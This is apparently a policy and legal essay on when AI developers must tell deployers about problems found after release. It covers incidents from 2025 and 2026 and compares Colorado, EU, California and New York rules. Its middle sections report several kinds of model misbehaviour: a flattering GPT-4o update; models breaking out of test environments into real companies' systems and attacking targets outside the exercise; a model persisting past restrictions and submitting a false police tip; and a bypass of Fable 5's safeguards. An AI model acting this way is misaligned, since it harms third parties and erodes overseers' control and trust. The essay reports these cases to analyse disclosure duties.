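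The dispute over the August report was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

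METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was therefore accurate on that measure, but readers could not tell whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A system card can mislead in the same way if a developer reports that a model scored below a danger threshold without saying how close it came.

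METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. That conclusion depended on the private version of the report and other unpublished data, so few outsiders could have reached it from the public version.

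In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR said it could share its main conclusions freely, but other experts have to take them largely on trust, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

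The terms of each review also affect how much readers can trust it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. For the November reviews, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. That right is valuable because it lets readers learn that evidence is missing.

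Developers sometimes correct themselves. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed in its August report that safeguards against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and downgraded a verdict from February. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap without access to Anthropic's records.

Corrections can also arrive too late to affect a deployer's choice. METR's review appeared nearly four months after July 15. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, and four days later it released Fable 5.2. A hospital that waited for an independent review of each model might never use a current one.

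METR was mostly examining Anthropic's internal research, which has little direct use for the hospital, but the same arrangement could cover the results that deployers need. Suppose the developer in the invented case had shown METR the 35% result and then redacted it to avoid attracting attackers. METR could still have told the public that the system card's account of hacking omitted important evidence. The hospital would not have known the new figure, but its technicians would have had a reason to ask for it before letting the assistant run programs.

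## What developers did when they found something after release

Since 2025, developers have several times had to tell the public about unwelcome findings about models already in use. Developers' statements and news reports show roughly when they knew and whom they told. Some findings concerned a new capability, and others a propensity, a failed safeguard, or a mistake in setting up a test. Deployers need to know which kind they are dealing with because a propensity, unlike a mistake in someone else's test, can turn up in their own products.

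### An update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. GPT-4o could already flatter people if asked, but further training had greatly increased its propensity to do so.

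Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But none of the company's launch tests measured excessive agreeableness, and the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later admitted that doing so was a mistake.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Decoder (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X on April 29 that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day. OpenAI published a statement late that night. VentureBeat (2025) notes that users had complained widely by then. OpenAI published a fuller explanation on May 2.

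OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference. It acknowledged that its release notes had left out too much, and promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT, along with their known limitations.

These posts were all public, so a hospital could have told staff who used ChatGPT to distrust its encouragement and recheck any advice it had given them since April 24. OpenAI's explanation covered only ChatGPT, so a business that had built a product on GPT-4o through the API could not tell from it whether the version in its own product had also changed.

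### The order that took two models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's noncitizen staff. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to Tom's Hardware.

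Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon report.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how much this revealed. Anthropic said the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". In its view, the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution. The administration took it more seriously. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's side, who said Anthropic had at first insisted that "this is not a real issue".

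The order is weak evidence that the model had shown a dangerous new ability, because the White House had other complaints. The White House had already threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat.

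Anthropic had already reported in the system card how well the same weights could hack without the safeguards. The Amazon researchers found a gap in the safeguards that let people reach some of that ability through the version on general sale. Outsiders have a harder time judging whether the researchers reached anything dangerous. Government researchers later confirmed that a new classifier blocked the technique, but that did not show how much harm the gap could have done.

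On June 26 the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer than those who bought access from Anthropic.

Anthropic announced the shutdown publicly, though customers would soon have noticed that their products had stopped working. They could do little except switch to another model. It is unclear when Anthropic learned of the bypass, or whether it told any customers about it before the order arrived.

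Anthropic gave more useful information when Fable 5 returned. It said it would notify users when the safeguards diverted a request to Opus 4.8. SecurityBrief reports that the company also warned of more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. A deployer could use this to retest its product before relying on the model again. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* told business readers not to assume they were getting the same service back.

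### Tests that reached real companies

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Anthropic then checked its own tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an unusually precise timeline:

- **July 23:** Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests.
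- **July 24:** It had identified three incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems.
- **July 27:** It notified Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and tried to contact the three organizations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.
- **July 30:** It published its account.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. The models involved included Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic used only internally. In the incident that later worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 put harmful software online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it.

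Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Its prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. A deployer that read this account could reasonably have done nothing, since its own product did not run on Irregular's test machines.

Five days later, AISI reported an incident that this kind of mistake could not explain. AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as it normally did in such tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. According to CyberScoop, AISI accepted that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree" but said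 it had not anticipated anything so severe.

On September 9, Anthropic revised its explanation of the July incidents. It now thought the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

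The setup error still mattered, because the models could not have reached those companies without a connection. But the new explanation, which came 41 days after the first, gave deployers a reason to pay attention. Anthropic said that its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

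Anthropic had described milder forms of both propensities in earlier system cards. A drug company in this position would have had to report the more serious forms as unexpected.

The September report also disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It had happened in January, but Anthropic's first search had missed it. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR's outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

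Most customers probably faced little risk. Anthropic considered the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, and it found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three original incidents. The partners using Mythos 5 for security work were operating in conditions closer to those of the tests. They could have kept their exercises off the internet and told the model exactly which systems it could access, a precaution Anthropic thought would probably have helped. Anthropic's July account describes notices to Irregular, the affected organizations and the operators of the site that had hosted the harmful software, but none to customers.

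Neither published rate is an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in a customer's product, and a deployer who treated either as one could have judged the risk too low or too high. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that total includes many runs in which the model may have had no reason to leave the test. AISI's test found nine in 43, or about one in five, in a single exercise with the safeguards off.

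### A false tip to the police

The next disclosure involved a model that ordinary customers were using. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a case.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to the police. Going by the dates, the delay was 81 days, though news reports have described it as two months. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the department's complaint that the company took months to inform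 it.

It is unclear when Anthropic found the submission, so slow detection may account for most of the 81 days. The police had a fair complaint either way, because a false tip could waste investigators' time or give a grieving family false hope, and only Anthropic could have known where this one came from.

Two days after contacting the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The paper covered several kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around limits on access to data. Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Persistence is a propensity, although Anthropic's decision to let its models act on real websites also contributed to what happened.

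Anthropic notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organizations in its report, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Deployers lost little by not having the names. A company whose assistant fills in web forms could still learn from the report that a person should approve each form before the assistant sends it. It is unclear whether Anthropic also wrote to such companies.

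### Two models and a hardened network

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) is the clearest of these cases about capability. It reports that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by AISI, without human help in every run they completed. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier simulated networks and no deliberately planted way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

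Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, its true success rate under those conditions is probably at least 78% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

The test conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, which may have made them look more capable than they were. The error in Anthropic's tests, by contrast, had exposed real companies to the models being tested. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the longer version of AISI's report, cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public use with the safeguards on.

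In August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned the public that the model might reach "critical", the highest danger level for hacking in the company's safety policy. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns* adds that the company suspended internal development work that lacked newly required security controls. Customers could therefore have already read about the suspicion that AISI's result supported.

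The commentator Goryachev reports that OpenAI also required an administrator at each business customer to switch on GPT-6 Astra manually, giving customers a chance to think before they used the model. This may work better than a later notice if deployers, like doctors, heed warnings more readily before they start using a product.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that during simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. AISI ran these tests before the model's public release but did not publish the results until September 28. A deployer deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised would have wanted them sooner.

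In response to the December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. Even a hospital that used no OpenAI model could follow this advice, since attackers might use one against it.

### How long each disclosure took

The table gives the dates for each finding. "Direct notice" means that a developer contacted someone individually.

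| Finding | Kind | When known | When public | Direct notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | Propensity, caused by an update | April 27, 2025 | April 29, 2025, with a fuller account on May 2 | None reported |
| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Safeguard failure; new capability disputed | Unclear | June 12, 2026, when Anthropic announced the shutdown | Unclear for customers |
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Setup error, later also propensities | July 24, 2026 | July 30, 2026; propensities on September 9 | Irregular and two of the three organizations, from July 27 |
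| Fourth break-in, from January 2026 | Setup error and possibly propensities | August 2026 | September 9, 2026 | Affected parties, date unclear |
| Mythos 5's actions in AISI's test | Propensity | Unclear | August 4, 2026; Anthropic's analysis on October 23 | Unclear |
| Haiku 4.5's false tip of July 18, 2026 | Propensity | Unclear | October 9, 2026 | Philadelphia police, on October 7 |
| Astra models break into Zero Energy | Capability | Unclear | December 1, 2026 | Unclear |

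Where both dates are known, the developers usually published within a week of discovering the problem. OpenAI took two days to publish about GPT-4o, and Anthropic took six to publish about the first three break-ins. Anthropic took longer with the fourth break-in, between 9 and 39 days, depending on when in August the company found it.

Most of the delay came before anyone noticed the break-ins. At least 85 days passed between the earliest of the first three and Anthropic's discovery of it, and at least six months passed in the fourth case. Anthropic had the records throughout but had not examined them closely enough. A deadline that starts only when a developer knows about a problem would not cover most of this time. A court applying constructive knowledge might ask how soon a reasonable company would have looked.

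OpenAI and Anthropic gave different reasons for what they had failed to say earlier. OpenAI had thought its update too minor to announce. Anthropic released its first account quickly, then spent longer on the analysis, which changed the conclusion. It did the same with AISI's incident and published its own assessment 80 days after AISI's report. An early notice followed by a correction is better than a long silence, as long as the people who read the notice also see the correction.

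None of these episodes closely matches the invented hospital case, in which the developer itself finds a latent capability. Zero Energy comes closest, but a government body ran that test and OpenAI already suspected the result. The evidence is therefore better on how developers disclose misbehaviour than on how they would disclose a latent capability.

### How the news reached deployers

In every episode, deployers could find the news in a public post. The developers said they directly contacted governments, testing partners and the victims of intrusions, but did not mention contacting businesses that had built products on the models. Some customers may have received emails or calls that never became public.

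The posts also appeared in different places, including company blogs, a government website and X. A small software firm would have needed to watch all of them and work out whether a post about a test concerned the model it was using.

Developers handle ordinary breakdowns more systematically. On July 22, 2026, the day before Anthropic began reviewing its tests, two of its models started returning errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5* (2026) records five updates on the company's status page in under two hours. It also lists the affected products, including the API, so customers could see at once whether the problem affected them.

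Anthropic has also used that page to report subtler faults. In September 2025 it reported bugs that had made some of its models' answers worse (Willison, 2025). One had affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4. Anthropic posted the notice after fixing the bugs, too late for customers to avoid the bad answers, but they knew which model and dates to check. A developer could announce a newly discovered capability or propensity on its own status page, naming the affected models and keeping the notice open until it had finished testing.

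## What statutes require developers to tell deployers

In the episodes since 2025, developers mostly chose whom to tell about a finding, and when. A few laws take away some of that choice. The laws differ in what triggers a notice, who receives it, how soon it is due and who enforces the duty. Most either cover a narrow kind of risk or require developers to notify a government office instead of their customers.

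### Colorado's first act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) contained an unusually direct duty for developers to warn deployers about something the developer found after release. It covered high-risk AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or medical care. The act targeted algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment that results from using an AI system.

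A developer had to disclose known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination to the state's attorney general and all known deployers. It had to do so without unreasonable delay, and no later than 90 days after its own continuing tests showed that a system in use had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or after a deployer sent it a credible report that the system had caused it.

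Neither event required a change to the model. Suppose the invented hospital group also uses its model to rank applicants for nursing jobs, and the developer discovers that the model has always marked down applicants over 50. Under the 2024 act, the developer would have had 90 days to tell every deployer it knew was using the system.

The duty had large gaps. It applied only once discrimination had probably happened, so a developer that discovered the bias before anyone used the system for hiring did not have to report it under this provision. A report from an academic or a rejected applicant did not start the reporting period, although the developer's own follow-up tests might. The developer could also withhold trade secrets and any information whose disclosure would create a security risk for the developer.

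The 90-day deadline is six times as long as the 15 days drug manufacturers get to report a serious and unexpected reaction. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about 90 days after Fable 5, so a notice about Fable 5 could have met the deadline and still arrived after many customers had stopped using the model.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A developer had a defence if it found a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, corrected it, and otherwise followed a recognized framework for managing AI risks. The defence gave developers some reason to keep looking for problems.

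According to a summary from the Colorado General Assembly, the first version of the bill would have required developers of general models to give deployers documentation to help them understand a model's capabilities and limitations. The signed act had no such requirement.

Colorado never enforced even the narrower version. Senate Bill 25B-004 delayed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on May 14, before the new start date.

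### What triggers notice under the replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from January 1, 2027. It regulates automated decision-making technology, which processes personal data and produces output that people use to make decisions about an individual. A developer's duties arise when the output materially influences a decision about someone's access to things like employment, insurance or health care. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes the act as narrower than its predecessor but notes that it applies to organizations of any size and to nonprofits.

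Developers must give deployers documentation that covers, among other things, the technology's intended uses and its "known limitations", including known risks. After that, they must notify each deployer of three kinds of event "within a reasonable time":

- material updates
- intentional and substantial modifications
- "changes to the intended use of, limitations for, or risk mitigation for" the technology.

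In the hiring example, the developer's duty to tell deployers depends heavily on the statute's wording. The developer has learned that the model marks down older applicants but has not changed the weights, the settings or anything else.

A material update is a new version, patch or revision, including revised documentation, that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the technology's performance in its intended use or the stated intended use itself. Correcting a document does not change how the model ranks nurses, so the correction would count only if it changed the stated intended use, for instance by telling customers to stop using the model for hiring. An intentional and substantial modification requires a deliberate change to the technology, and the developer has made none.

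That leaves changes to "limitations". The developer could argue that limitations are the restrictions and caveats it has written down, which change only when it rewrites them. The hospital group could reply that the act treats known risks as part of the known limitations, so these change when the developer learns of a new risk, even if nobody edits the document.

The hospital group has the better argument. The duty to make known limitations available applies "on and after" January 1, 2027, with no end date, and a developer does not fulfil it by providing documentation that omits a risk it knows about. But the point is open. *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, mentions only notice of material updates or modifications. The law firm Davis Polk likewise describes a duty to disclose "any material updates, modifications or changes", though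 neither description binds a court.

The developer's reading would also have the perverse result that a developer would have to notify customers if it responded to the discovery by adding a filter, because that would change its risk mitigation, but not if it did nothing.

On either reading, a developer's suspicion probably doesn't trigger a duty to tell deployers. Once the 90 days had started, the 2024 act required developers to disclose "reasonably foreseeable" risks as well as known ones, but the new act's documentation duty covers only known limitations. If a rival's similar model turned out to be biased, the developer could wait to tell deployers until it had tested its own model.

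| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Evidence that a system in use has caused discrimination | An update, a modification, or a change to intended use, limitations or risk mitigation |
| Discovery about an unchanged model | Covered, if it concerns discrimination | Arguable |
| Recipients | Attorney general and all known deployers | Each deployer |
| Deadline | 90 days at most | "A reasonable time" |
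| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The new act improves on the old one in some ways. It covers risks other than discrimination, and it addresses revisions that nobody notices. A developer may put the information in public release notes only if it also tells each deployer directly that it has published them. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have relied on a change log and a post on X to tell customers about a material change. The developer must also keep its notices and change logs for at least three years, which would help an investigator establish what it told customers and when.

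### How a general model can fall outside the act

Most developers of general models may never owe these notices. The act excludes technology that communicates in natural language to provide information, answer questions or generate content. The exclusion applies as long as nobody has marketed, configured or intended the technology for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in them. A developer controls its own policy and marketing, so it can satisfy much of this test with a sentence in its terms of service. A deployer that configures the model for hiring could still bring the resulting product within the act.

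Even then, the act might not cover the model's developer. The definition of a developer includes a company that makes a component designed or marketed for use in covered technology, but excludes a company that did not actually know someone else had built its component into covered technology. Constructive knowledge is not enough to defeat this exclusion, so a developer that never asks what its customers are building has a stronger claim to it than one that does. The act also excludes an earlier developer if an unaffiliated company has modified the technology in a way that changes its intended use.

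The notice duties also do not apply to health-care organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to companies providing services to them as "business associates", except for decisions about employment. Medical devices that the FDA oversees are exempt too. The act could therefore cover the hospital group's hiring tool but would not cover an assistant that recommends treatments to its doctors.

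The attorney general's office has proposed rules that would fill some of the gaps. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require a developer's disclosures to give deployers "accurate expectations" of known limitations and risks. This supports the hospital group's reading, because documentation that a discovery has made outdated would give deployers inaccurate expectations. The draft doesn't define "a reasonable time".

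The draft also covers companies in the middle of the chain. Its example is a business that builds an application on other companies' language models and sells it to customers. The business would have to obtain the model developers' documentation, as far as possible, and make it available to those customers if it sells the application for use in consequential decisions. It is unclear whether this documentation includes a notice the developer sends a year later.

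The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asks whether developers should have to disclose their test results and how they ran the tests, or state that they ran none. It also asks which information deployers are most likely to read. A rule requiring developers to disclose test conditions would especially help deployers interpret a figure such as 4%.

### Enforcement in Colorado

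The new act adds no right to sue. The attorney general can treat a violation as a deceptive trade practice, but until 2030 must first give the company 60 days to correct it if a correction seems possible. A company that violates the act knowingly or repeatedly loses that protection. The grace period removes much of the incentive to warn deployers on time, since a developer can send the notice after the attorney general complains.

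The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, wants even more leniency. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on its behalf for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. According to the letter, the attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but the promise is not binding and businesses cannot plan around it. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked the state for stronger rules.

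The act leaves product liability law in place, and complying with the act is no defence to a claim under another law. So a developer that has no duty under the act to notify the hospital group may still have one under the common law.

### The European Union's duty to inform

The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty. Article 53(1)(b) requires developers of general-purpose models to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The act calls these companies downstream providers. The hospital group would probably be one, because it built its own assistant.

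The documentation must give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and it must contain at least the items listed in Annex XII. These include the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy, its release date, the size and format of its inputs and outputs, its licence, and information about its training data.

Annex XII does not list test results, so a developer could fill in every item without disclosing the 35% figure or anything else about how well its model hacks. But the documentation must also provide a good understanding of the model's capabilities, and it hardly does so if it gives 4% when the developer has measured 35%. The developer must also keep the documentation up to date, whether or not the weights change. Of the laws compared here, this one offers the clearest basis for requiring developers to disclose a latent capability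 to deployers.

Even so, it falls short of a duty to warn. "Make available" does not clearly mean "send", so a developer might comply by posting a revised document that the hospital never opens. Article 53 sets no deadline for revisions. It also protects trade secrets, and exempts models released under a free and open-source licence unless they pose "systemic risk". The act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the leading models exceed.

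These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that signed the transparency chapter promise to answer a downstream provider's request for further information it needs about capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The hospital group could therefore get the 35% figure, but only if it knew to ask for it.

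The Code sets firmer deadlines for reporting to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general models. A developer of a model with systemic risk must send the Office a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health. The developer must also update its risk report to the Office if it has reason to think its assessment is no longer sound. A better elicitation method could give it such a reason. So if the researchers measured 35% after reporting 4%, the Office might learn of the new result before any hospital did.

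### Liability for software in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives developers a financial reason to notify deployers, though it does not require them to. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states must write it into national law.

The directive holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the instructions and warnings that came with it. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The previous directive, from 1985, applied this test to the time when the product went into circulation. The new one also applies it to the period when the product remained under the manufacturer's control.

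This change matters for latent capabilities. A developer that sells access through an API keeps control of its model. If researchers published a scaffold three months after release and harm followed, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the scaffold was unknown at release. A developer that publishes weights has a better argument that its control ended when people downloaded them, although the directive also treats the ability to supply updates as a form of control.

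The hospital group could not use the directive, because only natural persons can claim. A patient could sue if an attack caused them physical injury or a medically recognized psychological injury. Someone whose records an attacker only copied probably could not, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data but not its theft. Any model released before December 9, 2026 stays under the old rules unless the developer later modifies it substantially.

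### Laws that warn the state

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report certain events to state officials. Neither law requires developers to tell deployers about capabilities discovered after release.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places further duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deployers can read these reports, but a developer that discovers something about an unchanged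 model does not have to publish a new one.

After release, the main duty under SB 53 is to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to the weights or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
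- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A 35% success rate in a planned test is none of these. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would probably not qualify either, because they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal them.

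SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that left the 4% figure on its website might violate this rule if the higher rate implied a catastrophic risk, though a success rate against test networks probably would not imply one by itself. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and deployers cannot sue under the act.

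Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. From January 1, 2027, large developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

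Colorado's separate law on chatbots also relies on reports to officials. Companies that operate chatbots will have to report to the attorney general every year, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

Telling officials first is useful because they can compare reports from several companies and keep a dangerous detail confidential while the developer prepares a safeguard. But an emergency office does not know which hospitals use the model and cannot disconnect their tools. Unless officials pass the information on, the people best able to prevent an attack will not receive it.

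Federal law could also displace these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticizing Colorado's 2024 act. The order cannot override a state statute without an act of Congress or a court ruling. On November 20, 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the new Colorado act to take effect in January.

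### Two proposals

Two proposals would treat AI as a product and make developers liable for failing to warn about it. US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim against developers, with inadequate warnings as one of the grounds. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

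The other proposal is Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The bill would settle the dispute over whether a model is a product by declaring that the most capable models are products, even if the developer supplies them as a service. A model could be defective if its developer "knew or should have known" of a risk and failed to give warnings adequate to help distributors, deployers and end users avoid the harm.

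That wording covers the hospital case better than any statute in force. It names deployers, includes constructive knowledge, and does not depend on an update. The test is whether the warning would have enabled the deployer to avoid the harm, so a vague notice that hacking ability had increased might not be enough. The wording would also cover many fine-tuned copies of published weights, because a developer would remain responsible for changes it should have known the release would make possible.

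The bill would require developers to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, a court could infer that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. The bill would also void any contract that makes a customer cover the developer's liability.

Deployers might have mixed feelings about the bill, since it would make every company in the chain jointly liable if its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. Suppose a jury awards a patient $10 million and holds the developer 70% responsible and the hospital group 30%. The patient could collect the full amount from the hospital group, which would then have to recover $7 million from the developer. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the hospital group would bear the loss, even though the developer had concealed the 35% result.

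Developers also object that the bill would apply to any harm that occurs after it takes effect, regardless of when they released the model. A company could therefore be liable for weights it published years earlier and cannot recall. Because developers could be sued for warning too little but face no penalty for warning too much, they may also warn customers about every suspicion. The adequacy test only partly limits this, because it doesn't discourage developers from sending many specific warnings. Ramakrishnan's objection that product liability focuses too narrowly on consumers is weaker here, since the bill covers published weights and harm to people who never used the model.

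Neither proposal sets a deadline for notices or creates an office to receive them. Both rely on developers' fear of being sued after someone has been hurt, so a developer that thinks harm is unlikely might wait to give notice.

### The hospital group under each law

The table uses the 35% result from the hacking tests again, on the assumption that the hospital group is located where the law applies, the developer is large enough to be covered, and nobody has yet suffered harm. For the Product Liability Directive, a further assumption is that the developer released the model after December 9, 2026.

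| Law | Does the 35% result trigger a duty? | Who receives notice | Deadline | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act (never took effect) | No, because hacking is not discrimination | Known deployers and the attorney general | 90 days | Attorney general |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No for the assistant; arguable for a hiring tool, if the result is a "known risk" of using it | Each deployer | "A reasonable time" | Attorney general |
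| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | Probably, because the documentation is out of date | Downstream providers, though perhaps only through a revised document | None stated | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, if the hospital group asks; perhaps also an updated risk report | The hospital group; the AI Office for the risk report | Normally 14 days after a request | European Commission, through the AI Act |
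| EU Product Liability Directive | No duty to notify, but silence could help an injured patient's claim | Nobody | None | Injured people, in national courts |
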